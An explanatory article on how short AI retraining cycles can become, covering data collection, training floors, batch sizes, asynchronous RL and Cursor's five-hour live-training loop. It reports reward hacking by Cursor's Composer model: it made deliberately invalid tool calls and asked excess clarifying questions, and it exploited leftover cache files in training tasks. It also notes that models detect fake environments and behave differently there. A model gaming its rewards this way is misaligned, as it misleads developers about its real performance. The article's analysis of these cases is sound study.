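# How short can an AI retraining cycle get? Minimum times for data, training, testing and release

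## What is a retraining cycle, and what could set a minimum length for it?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. Once a company puts a model into service, the weights normally stay fixed until a newer version replaces it, so the company has to train again to adjust the weights in response to faults that users find. A retraining cycle is the sequence of steps from collecting data on a deployed model to putting an updated model into full use. AI systems now do part of the programming and analysis in that sequence. How much could they shorten it, and how much time would remain if their share of the work took no time at all?

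### Training, checkpoints and deployment

Developers build a model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. In some of it, the model imitates good examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt at a task is called an episode. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test, go back to, or train further.

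Deployment also comes in two forms, internal and public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". Public deployment may come later, or never. This affects timing because a company's own staff can work with a new model while outside users are still on the old one.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that nobody changes the weights any further. The tests depend on this step, because their results describe the released model only if it is the same one the testers examined.

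### Three kinds of update

"Retraining" covers jobs of very different sizes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, has published accounts of all of them.

The smallest retraining job is an update from live user feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The company reports completing this loop as often as every five hours. Training, evaluation and release are still separate steps, and each checkpoint's weights stay fixed while people use it.

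A post-training refresh is larger. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5 starts from the same openly available checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The company constructs these exercises, for instance by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. Cursor also added a method that gives feedback at the exact point in an episode where the model went wrong. The company mentions some continued pretraining too, so the line between a refresh and a new base model is not perfectly clear.

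The largest job is training a new base model from scratch, which can occupy a huge cluster of chips for months. Cursor reports that it is training one with SpaceXAI that is significantly larger and will take ten times more total computing work.

These jobs do not substitute for one another. A live-feedback update nudges an existing model towards what its users have just rewarded. A refresh can teach new skills but keeps the base model's size and most of its knowledge. The minimum length of a retraining cycle therefore depends on the job, and we can infer very little from a five-hour live-feedback update about how soon a company could replace a base model.

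### What must wait for what

Full Stack Deep Learning's *Continual Learning*, a lecture from a course on building machine-learning products, lists the steps in the first half of the retraining cycle as logging, data curation, a trigger for retraining, dataset formation, training, and offline testing. For a large language model, the second half adds red-teaming (trying to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards, so that the faults can be fixed), a decision to release, and usually a staged rollout, in which a growing share of users receives the model, with checks between stages.

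| Stage | What must exist before it starts | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A model in use | Preparation of the earliest data |
| Preparing data | The first logs | Collection of later data |
| Training | A starting checkpoint and some prepared data | Preparation of later batches |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | A checkpoint to test | Training, if testers accept unfinished checkpoints |
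| Internal deployment | A checkpoint that passed early tests | Further testing |
| Decision to release | Results on the final checkpoint | Drafting of the documents |
| Staged rollout | The decision, then good results at each step | Data collection for the next cycle |

Much of this can overlap. Testers can build their tests before the model exists and rehearse them on early checkpoints. But some testing has to come after the last change to the weights, for the reason Oxford's researchers give. If testers find a serious fault then, the model has to go back to training and through the final tests again. The steps of a staged rollout also have to happen in order, because the purpose of releasing to 1% of users is to learn something before releasing to 10%.

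### Cycle time and release interval

Cycle time is how long one sequence takes from start to finish. Release interval is the time between one release and the next. Cycles can overlap, so the interval can be much shorter than the cycle. The two are easy to confuse when a company announces new versions every few weeks.

Suppose that a cycle takes 12 weeks and that the company starts a new one every 3 weeks. Four cycles are then under way at once, and from week 12 onwards users get a new model every 3 weeks. Now suppose that the model released in week 12 has a fault that went unnoticed in testing. The releases of weeks 15, 18 and 21 come from cycles that began in weeks 3, 6 and 9, before the faulty model was released. The first cycle that starts with data on the fault begins in week 12 and produces a release in week 24. Anything the company learns from a released model therefore still takes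 12 weeks to reach users, or up to 15 if it comes just after a cycle has finished collecting data.

If the company started cycles twice as often, it would have eight running at once, at roughly double the cost, and the longest wait would fall only from 15 weeks to 13.5. It could also add the lesson by hand to a cycle that is already running, which is probably what a team would do with a serious fault. That shortens the cycle for this one lesson, but the team must still repeat any tests the change has made out of date.

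### A formula for the speed-up

Let F be the time in a cycle that AI help cannot shorten and C the time that it can, both in days, and let s be the factor by which AI help speeds up the compressible part. If the two parts follow one another, the cycle time is

T(s) = F + C/s

For example, if F is 8 days and C is 12 days, the cycle lasts 20 days without AI help. It lasts 14 days at s = 2, 9.2 days at s = 10 and 8.12 days at s = 100, and it never falls below 8 days, however large s is. Going from s = 1 to s = 2 saves 6 days, while going from s = 10 to s = 100 saves about one. At s = 10, cutting a day from F shortens the cycle by a full day, but cutting a day from C shortens it by about two and a half hours.

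Amdahl's law in computing rests on the same reasoning. When only part of a program can run on many processors at once, the rest limits the speedup from adding processors. Here 60% of the cycle can be compressed, so the cycle can become at most 2.5 times as fast.

The formula makes two simplifications. It gives every compressible task the same speed-up, s, though AI help may greatly speed up writing a test and barely speed up judging an ambiguous result. It also assumes that tasks run one after another, but when they run side by side, only the slowest determines the length of the cycle. For example, if 6 days of compressible evaluation work runs alongside a fixed 4-day outside review (again assumed), the evaluation determines the length until AI help makes it 1.5 times as fast. After that, the review does, and speeding up the evaluation further does not shorten the cycle. AI help can therefore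 double a team's output without shortening its cycle if a fixed task already determines the length.

### Four sources of a floor

A floor is the shortest time a stage can take, however much AI helps. F is the sum of the floors along the slowest chain of stages. Floors have different causes, and it helps to distinguish them because the way to lower a floor depends on its cause.

One limit on the length of a cycle is the time needed for training, which is the computation required divided by the available computing power. More chips shorten this time only up to a point, because training runs in steps and each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Cursor reports that calculating and applying the weight update takes 0.2 seconds per step on a model with a trillion weights. Assuming a run of 50,000 steps, that operation alone would take nearly three hours, not counting the much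 heavier work of processing the data.

The time that events take in the world can also limit a retraining cycle. A developer who wants to know whether a user kept a piece of code has to wait until the user has had the chance to discard it. Jackson and colleagues put this wait at under an hour for Composer, and they expect it to grow as models take on longer tasks and users check in less often. The gap between a model's action and the moment when anyone can judge the result is the feedback delay. Adding chips does not shorten it, though in some cases a faster model could shorten part of it. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, points out that a model must do two hours' worth of computer work before anyone can see whether it did it right. A faster model could finish some of that work sooner, but it would still have to wait for websites or other people to respond.

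The need to detect rare faults also sets a minimum length. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. A developer would have to check about 30,000 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. That would take an hour for a service with 30,000 conversations an hour, and a month for one with 1,000 a day. More users or more simulated cases would shorten this wait, but not the feedback delay. If users' reactions take an hour to appear, even a million users can't supply any within ten minutes.

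The last cause is choice. Review periods, legal notice periods and a company's own caution take time because people decided they should. People can quickly shorten these delays, or lengthen them after an accident. But choice can overlap with the other causes. A company might hold a new model at 1% of users for a week because it needs a week's traffic to detect a serious fault. Shortening the period would then give the company less information about whether the model has such a fault.

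### Learning on the job

Much of the interest in cycle length comes from a dispute about what models with fixed weights can do. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in June 2025 that "the lack of continual learning is a huge huge problem". He argued that an employee becomes useful by building up context, examining failures and picking up small improvements, whereas a model offers only the abilities it came with and loses whatever it learned about your preferences when the session ends. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed about the bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful of a solution.

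Patel's claim is about usefulness. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on language-model agents, makes the matching claim about danger most clearly. It argues that when a model learns after release, its goals can change after testing is over, and safety training is no longer the last thing to shape it. A model with fixed weights and no lasting memory avoids those particular risks, but that does not mean it is safe, or that nobody need worry until a new method arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues directly against that inference. Patel does not make it either, and Patel's essay calls preparing for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 sensible.

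In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that companies can get most of the benefit of continual learning without any new method, because a model's behaviour can change without retraining. A model can write short notes to itself, which it sees at the start of every later session, and keep longer documentation on disk to consult when needed. With invented but plausible figures (ten tasks a day, 1,000 words or word-pieces of notes for each, and room for 500,000), the notes would take 50 days to fill the space. By then the company would have released a better model, which would receive the notes and compress them. The notes and documentation supply the facts of the particular job, and each new release supplies general gains in ability. HunterJay adds in a footnote that if the 50 days shrank to a day or an hour, the process would become "functionally identical to continual learning".

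*RADE* (2026), which proposes a design for running language models safely, argues for keeping lessons in memory rather than in weights because an operator can correct or delete a note without retraining the model. However, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* points out that a model which accumulates memories also accumulates beliefs and habits, so its behaviour can drift even if its weights stay the same.

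Patel thought notes too brittle for most work outside software, because so much of what a person learns on a job is hard to write down. HunterJay answers that models have just been bad at writing notes for themselves and that reinforcement learning could train them to do it well, but calls the training scheme an untested sketch. Retraining regularly on everyone's use has critics too. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a company that folds successful coding sessions into a new model every month. It calls the idea tempting and sensible but rejects it as a substitute for continual learning. Training on new material also tends to damage old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static.

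The two sides disagree about how good notes can become, and only experiments will settle that. A separate problem with the footnote about releases a day or an hour apart is that it shortens the release interval, but learning on the job requires a short cycle time. A company with a 12-week cycle could overlap enough cycles to release a model every day, but its users would still get lessons 12 weeks old. For retraining to stand in for learning on the job, the whole cycle has to become short, including the stages where a person or a waiting period sets the pace. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* includes a guess that companies that keep their fastest-learning models in-house will release snapshots about as often as they can test them thoroughly, which suggests that testing would set the pace.

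## How soon does deployment yield enough data to train on?

A developer can learn from a deployed model only after enough people have used it and their reactions have come in. The two shortest well-documented waits, both at Cursor, last a few hours. They involve products in which users react soon after the model acts.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Jackson and colleagues described the live training of Cursor's Composer model, which Cursor calls real-time RL, in March 2026. In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes), turns the responses into rewards, and uses them to update all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for abilities that have got worse, using tests that include CursorBench, its own set of software tasks. If the results are good, the checkpoint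 goes live. Cursor reports that the whole cycle takes five hours.

Five hours is enough only because Cursor has so much traffic. Assuming an average of 100,000 tokens per session, five billion tokens would take 50,000 sessions. A product with 1,000 sessions a day would need 50 days to collect that many.

To see whether the training helped, Cursor ran A/B tests on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. With the new version, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. If the percentages are relative, as they appear to be, a dissatisfaction rate of 10% (assumed) would fall to about 9.7%. Distinguishing a difference that small from chance takes many users, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margin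 of error, or how many updates produced the improvement. From the five-hour figure, we can tell how often Cursor can change the model, but much less about how far one change improves it.

A model trained by reinforcement learning on real users' interactions can still find a way to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1 (assumed values), a task with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

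In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some such questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not spotted the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

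Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in live training, because real users want their work done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This seems right for the broken calls. The clarifying questions are a harder case, since users may not mind an extra one. Each checkpoint might also ask only slightly more questions than the last, and a test against the previous checkpoint could easily miss the increase. With an update every five hours, such increases could add up over more than 30 updates a week.

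### Why each update needs fresh data

Cursor had already tried live training on Tab, a much smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. At that rate, Tab handled about 25 to 33 million requests per round, though it does not show a suggestion for every request. The 1.5 to 2 hours do not include the training itself, so they are not directly comparable with Composer's five hours.

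Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate Tab's reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer bad ones. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in this way. Much the same arithmetic led Composer to ask clarifying questions, but in that product holding back was often the wrong choice.

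Tab's training method explains why the data has to be fresh. It relies on this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action, π for the probability that the model takes that action, and R for the reward. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward, J. The right side is an average, E, over actions taken by the model with those exact weights. Once the weights change, the formula no longer holds for the recorded suggestions, because a different model made them. The old data also contains no reactions to suggestions that only the new model would make.

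Data is "on-policy" when it comes from the same model that the developer is training. Composer's data is fully or almost fully on-policy, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A company can usually overlap its cycles, so that the time between releases is shorter than a cycle. Cycles can't overlap in a fully on-policy loop, because each one needs users' reactions to the checkpoint that the last one produced. Composer's cycle time and release interval are therefore both roughly five hours.

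Developers can relax this rule if they accept some loss. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure. Dzhulgakov says that in simulated training the two companies keep all their chips busy by using episodes from a slightly older version of the model, and lose perhaps a few percent by doing so. Cassano says the live loop is fully on-policy, so chips sit idle for long periods.

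### What the loop leaves out

The live loop improves a model that already works. Cassano calls this a paradox, because users won't give feedback on a bad model, so Cursor has to teach reasoning and tool use in simulation before users see the model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two earlier phases, continued pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning, and the five hours includes neither. Dzhulgakov compares live training to the cherry on top. Composer's users also do one kind of work, and their reactions are easy to record. A company with a general-purpose assistant would have more kinds of behaviour to test before each release, and no signal as clear as whether a programmer kept the code.

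All the figures come from Cursor, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports has since become part of SpaceXAI. In August 2026, Cursor's website still described several live-trained checkpoints a day, but the company's announcement of Composer 2.5 gave no new results for the loop. *RL in Real Life*, by the investment firm Greylock, names Cognition, another maker of coding tools, as an early user of live learning from accepted suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) presents an open-source imitation of the Tab loop, though its makers would need Cursor's traffic to match Cursor's speed. GitHub has a similar product that predicts a programmer's next edit, but it has updated the model much less often, with several major updates since launch. Millions of quick reactions make a loop of a few hours possible, but a company still has to build the system that uses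 them.

### Waiting for the outcome

Composer's feedback delay, now under an hour, could grow to several hours as its tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to then become less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. Cursor is shortening the interval between updates for now, but Cassano expects it will have to lengthen the interval again as tasks grow. Better models could therefore slow this part of the cycle.

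Rarer feedback is also harder to learn from. When a long session gets only one score, the model has to learn about every decision in it from that score, and Cursor notes that an episode can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final score.

Suppose now that a developer wants a model to write changes that are still working three days later. Let n be the number of outcomes that one update needs, r the number of tasks that users bring each day, D the feedback delay, and P the time for training, testing and release. If training starts when the last outcome arrives, the cycle takes

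T = n/r + D + P

Take n as one million, D as three days and P as five hours, all assumed.

| Tasks a day | Time to collect a million tasks | Wait for the last outcome | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 days | 3 days | 13 days 5 hours |
| 1 million | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days 5 hours |
| 10 million | 2.4 hours | 3 days | 3 days 7 hours |
| 100 million | 14 minutes | 3 days | 3 days 5 hours |

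More users shorten only the first term. Going from 100,000 tasks a day to a million saves nine days, and the next hundredfold increase saves less than one. Faster computers shorten only the last term, so if training, testing and release took 30 minutes instead of five hours, the cycle in the bottom row would still last three days and about 45 minutes. The developer can start training on the first outcomes while later ones are still coming in, but the first outcome doesn't arrive until day three.

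The company could keep releasing a checkpoint every five hours while it waits for outcomes. But by the time they arrive, the live model would be 14 updates past the one that produced them, so the data would be far from on-policy. The company could instead keep the model fixed for three days between updates. A combination looks more practical, with frequent small updates trained on quick reactions and a slower loop for results that take days.

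The number of users also overstates the usable data, because contracts and consent limit what a company can train on. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that from 24 April 2026 GitHub would train on data from individual subscribers to Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out, but not on data from business customers. This limit reduces r but does not change D.

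### Using early signs in place of late outcomes

A developer who can't wait three days can train on signals that arrive sooner. The system in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns from whatever follows each action, such as the user's next reply or the output of a command. These signals can arrive within seconds.

Early signs can differ from the outcome the developer cares about. Suppose, for illustration, that users eventually undo 20% of a model's changes, but only a quarter of those within the first day. After one day, users have undone 5% of the changes, and the developer can't tell the 15% that will fail later from the 80% that will last. Training on one-day survival teaches the model to write code that lasts a day, which may be nearly the same as writing good code. It may also reward changes whose faults take longer to appear, and the developer needs the later outcomes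 to find out.

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) combines hints from the middle of a task with the delayed result for the whole task. On realistic coding benchmarks, its method beat approaches that used fixed settings or simple rules. The method adjusts a model's internal activity while the model runs, so it is not a retraining cycle, but a retraining cycle could use the same combination. The early hints let learning start sooner, but nobody can correct a misleading hint until the late result arrives.

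### Simulated users and environments

Another reply is that a developer can skip the wait by simulating the work. Most of Composer's training already happens this way. Dzhulgakov points out that the model can attempt a simulated task 16 or 128 times, but a live request only once. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the other four are clearly the model's mistakes. After a single failed live attempt, nobody can tell whether the model did badly or the task was impossible. A failed simulation also uses only some computing time, whereas a failed live attempt annoys a customer.

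Jackson and colleagues say that the computer on which Composer runs its commands is much easier to simulate than the user who directs it, and that a model of the user introduces its own errors. Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake, and then behave differently than they would in production, trying tricks that earn a better reward. Even a faithful copy of a codebase leaves loopholes. While training on tasks that asked it to rebuild deleted features, Composer 2.5 recovered one deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another task it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both with monitoring tools.

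For an outcome that takes three days, a simulation must predict what would happen over those days. Sometimes it can do this well. For example, a program can process three days' worth of simulated requests in an hour, which will reveal faults that depend only on the number of requests. But the simulation will miss faults that depend on what customers decide to do with the program unless it includes a good model of customers, which the developer can build and check only with real outcomes. Simulation can therefore remove the wait from an individual cycle when someone has already collected those outcomes, but it becomes less reliable as the new model's behaviour moves away from what the old data covers.

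Developers of other automated systems have kept the live test for this reason. In *AgentX* (2026), AI agents write and evaluate changes to an industrial recommendation system. The paper describes live A/B test results as noisy and delayed, but the agents still treat them as the authoritative signal on whether to keep a change.

### Could AI learn from much less data?

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the need for data will slow AI progress without stopping it. It distinguishes data quantity (more of the same), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of skills that are missing altogether). Today's methods need a huge number of examples, and Forethought expects that AI systems will still need far more than a person does when they first match human AI researchers. It expects these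 systems to then become superintelligent at AI research, and after that to find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does.

Forethought argues that a learning method developed on digital tasks could also work in real workplaces, because learning methods transfer well even though trained models transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet the same method, AlphaZero, mastered both. With a method that good, 1,000 people in each job could record their work for four months and supply 300 years of experience. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the period of rapid self-improvement.

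All of this reduces n in the formula above. If an update needed 1,000 outcomes instead of a million, a product with 100,000 tasks a day would collect them in 14 minutes instead of ten days, but D would still be three days. The same applies to the recordings. Four thousand people could supply as many years of experience in one month, but none of their recordings would show how a decision turned out after two months.

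It is still unclear whether n will fall that far. Forethought's evidence is mostly that humans manage it and that earlier learning methods transferred. Forethought also accepts that training on purely synthetic data often works less well than training on a mix that includes some human data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the opposing case. In it, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because it sits in people's unwritten knowledge or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, he suspects it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and that the first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says he can hire only so many top experts to design them.

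AI companies also need access to the data, and Forethought acknowledges that many firms refuse to share theirs because it sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a model that only the firm supplying the data may use. The second arrangement seems easier to agree on, but each model then learns from only one firm's outcomes, which loses the advantage of pooling data across firms.

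The two camps mostly agree that some feedback will be slow. Transformer reports that even the optimists expect delays when experiments have to run one after another, such as an AI that might wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Self-driving cars face milder delays, but they have still taken decades because safety and practical considerations limit how fast each round of learning can go. AlphaZero, by contrast, mastered chess in four hours of playing against itself. Coding is close to the fast end of this range, with feedback in about an hour today and in several hours if tasks lengthen as Cursor expects.

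## How fast can reinforcement learning run when compute is plentiful?

Most reinforcement learning uses simulated tasks, so a developer can start it without waiting for users. More chips shorten the training, but some parts have to happen one after another, however many chips the developer owns.

### One step of training

Training repeats a short sequence of steps, often thousands of times. The current model runs a batch of episodes, a program or a judge model scores them, and the training machines update the weights. They then send the new weights to the machines that generate episodes, which load them and start again.

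Cursor and Fireworks have described how long these jobs took for Composer 2. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dzhulgakov says that an episode reproduces a whole coding session, with perhaps 50 turns, and lasts five to ten minutes or longer. A training step takes 5 to 15 minutes and produces a new copy of the weights, about a terabyte. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sends just the differences, which are a handful of gigabytes according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Sending them to another continent usually takes under a minute, and the machines that generate episodes stop for about 30 seconds to load them. The transfer runs in the background, so the training machines don't wait for it. Generating episodes and computing the update therefore take most of the time.

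### Two floors

Let W be the computation that a whole run needs, in chip-hours, and C the number of chips. Let K be the number of successive updates and t the shortest possible time from one update to the next. The run time T has to satisfy both of these:

T ≥ W/C

T ≥ K × t

The work floor, W/C, falls as chips are added. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, reports that training one of them, R1-Zero, took 198 hours on 512 chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours. If the work divided perfectly, ten times as many chips would finish it in about 20 hours.

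Each update starts from the previous one's weights, so updates have to run one after another. A run of K updates that take time t each therefore lasts at least K × t, the sequence floor. Assuming 1,000 updates of 10 minutes each, that is 10,000 minutes, or about 7 days. Adding chips can shorten each update at first, because the chips share out the episodes in a batch. It stops helping when each chip has so little to do that exchanging results between chips takes up most of the step.

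Now suppose each update also has to wait for a fresh batch of hour-long episodes. The waiting takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, and the 10-minute updates bring the total to nearly 49 days. Twice as many chips could run twice as many episodes at once, but each episode would still take an hour. To finish sooner, the developer has to make fewer updates, stop waiting for the episodes, or make the episodes shorter.

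### How large a batch is useful?

A developer can use larger batches to learn more from each update and so make fewer updates. A single episode is a poor guide to how the weights should change, because the model may have succeeded by luck. Averaging over many episodes cancels much of this noise. Once the average is accurate, though, adding more episodes barely improves the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the benefit runs out. Let B be the batch size, S the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance, and E the number of training examples needed. S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. We can write their result as

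S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

B_crit is the critical batch size, equal to E_min/S_min. At roughly this size, the noise in the average is as large as the signal. Doubling a batch well below B_crit nearly halves the number of updates and uses little extra data. Once the batch is well above B_crit, doubling it again saves almost no updates and nearly doubles the data used.

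| Batch size | Updates needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of B_crit | 5 × minimum | 1.25 × minimum |
| B_crit | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 × minimum | 5 × minimum |
| 16 × B_crit | 1.06 × minimum | 17 × minimum |

Suppose the run of 1,000 ten-minute updates uses a batch of exactly the critical size. With four times the batch and four times the chips, it would need 625 updates and take 4.3 days instead of 7, at 2.5 times the cost. Even with an infinitely large batch, it would need 500 updates and take about 3.5 days.

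McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20, for a small network that reconstructs images of house numbers, to over 10 million, for agents playing the team video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a single run. They expected it to be larger for complex tasks and for tasks with rare rewards or long time horizons. If that holds for language-model agents, a company can usefully apply more chips to each update when it trains for harder work. But the theory assumes well-tuned training and predicts the critical batch size only to within a factor of about ten.

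Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on modern language models at the Chinese company Tencent in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained an open model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on AIME, an American high-school competition. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. They used the same machines throughout and varied only the number of problems per update and the size of each change to the weights.

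| Problems per update | Updates | Answers used | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 hours |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 hours |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 hours |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 hours |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 hours |

Up to a batch of 1,024 problems, the model learned as much from each answer as before, so a batch eight times the size needed an eighth as many updates. Beyond that it needed roughly 60% more answers, though the researchers could only estimate this because they tested the model at intervals. Their measurements of noise fit the theory. Doubling the batch should shrink the noise to 0.71 of its previous size, but going from 2,048 to 4,096 problems shrank the measured noise only to 0.82.

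The time fell by only 29% while the number of updates fell by 88%, because the same machines had nearly the same work to do. The saving came from chips generating answers more efficiently when they handle many at once. A developer with more machines could save much more time. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 project that used 32 times as many chips to cut the training of an image classifier from 29 hours to one. The developer also has to retune the training for each batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch to 256 without retuning, the run took 16.9 hours, longer than with the smaller batch.

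Fifteen updates is very few, and other runs may need more. Cassano describes reinforcement learning as having an early phase, in which a model improves very quickly, and a later one, in which each further gain takes a lot of computation. A run meant to improve an already strong model will probably need many more updates.

### Training without waiting for the slowest episode

In synchronous training, the developer generates a whole batch of episodes, computes the update, and only then starts the next batch. Every update has to wait for the slowest episode. If 999 episodes take ten minutes and one takes an hour, most of the machines are idle for 50 minutes. Dzhulgakov estimates that this arrangement leaves about half of a developer's capacity idle, because the training machines wait while episodes run and the machines that run episodes wait during the update.

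Asynchronous training keeps both groups of machines busy. The machines that generate episodes use the latest weights they have received, and the training machines take finished episodes as they arrive. If episodes take an hour and updates take 10 minutes, the first update starts after an hour, and the run then completes one update every 10 minutes. It finishes in about 7 days instead of nearly 49, but the developer needs enough machines to keep about six batches in progress at once.

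The drawback is that the data is no longer on-policy. While an hour-long episode runs, the training machines complete six updates, so the episode shows how a model six versions old behaves. Researchers call this gap staleness and measure it in updates. It is roughly

staleness = episode length / time between updates

If a developer halves the time between updates, staleness doubles. Faster training machines therefore make the data worse unless episodes also get shorter. If the data is stale enough, training can start to make the model worse.

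*GAC* (2026) compares synchronous training with training on episodes that are all 16 updates old. A model with 8 billion weights averaged 53.8% on reasoning benchmarks when trained synchronously. With the old episodes, established methods for coping with old data scored 4 to 5 points lower, but a new correction reached 53.7%. When episodes were 32 updates old, training without any correction collapsed.

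*COPC* (2026) reports that its asynchronous method trained 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, cutting training time by about 41%. The method compares each token's probability under the old and new weights. If the two differ too much, it leaves the token out of the update and gives it less influence when estimating how good each action was. The benefits lasted even when episodes were 64 updates old. In a search-task experiment, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training.

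An episode also gets staler while it waits in a queue for the training machines. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this waiting from the staleness that builds up while the episode runs, and proposes rejecting episodes that have become too stale. This works well for the queue, but staleness from the episode itself is harder to remove because long episodes are always the stalest. Rejecting the stalest data would mostly remove long episodes, which probably include the hardest tasks. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a simulation of this situation in which longer answers arrive later. Instead of rejecting data, *Stale but Stable* (2026) limits how far the stalest tokens in a batch can move the weights and treats the rest normally. Cursor loads new weights in the middle of an episode, so at least the later part comes from a fresher model.

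These corrections may not be enough for the longest tasks. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) describes 78 evaluation runs of AI agents on software projects, which averaged more than 4.3 hours, with the longest taking more than 12. Training episodes could be just as long. With an update every 10 minutes, an average run would be about 26 updates old when it finished, and the longest would be more than 72 updates old, beyond the 64 that *COPC* covers. Updating every 20 minutes would halve the staleness, but it would also double the sequence floor unless larger batches reduced the number of updates.

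Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from benchmark scores of small open models. Dzhulgakov's estimate of a few percent for Composer 2, a far larger model, is consistent with the better of these results, but Cursor has not published a comparison with synchronous training.

### What fixes the length of an episode

Part of an episode's length is the time the model takes to write, which it does one token at a time because each token depends on the previous one. Li and colleagues explain that a chip working on a few episodes spends much of its time reading the weights from memory, and that working on many episodes at once lets them share each read. In one of their experiments, quadrupling the batch on the same machines raised the time to collect it only from 39 to 68 seconds. More chips therefore produce more episodes, but they do little to shorten each episode except by letting each chip handle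 fewer at once.

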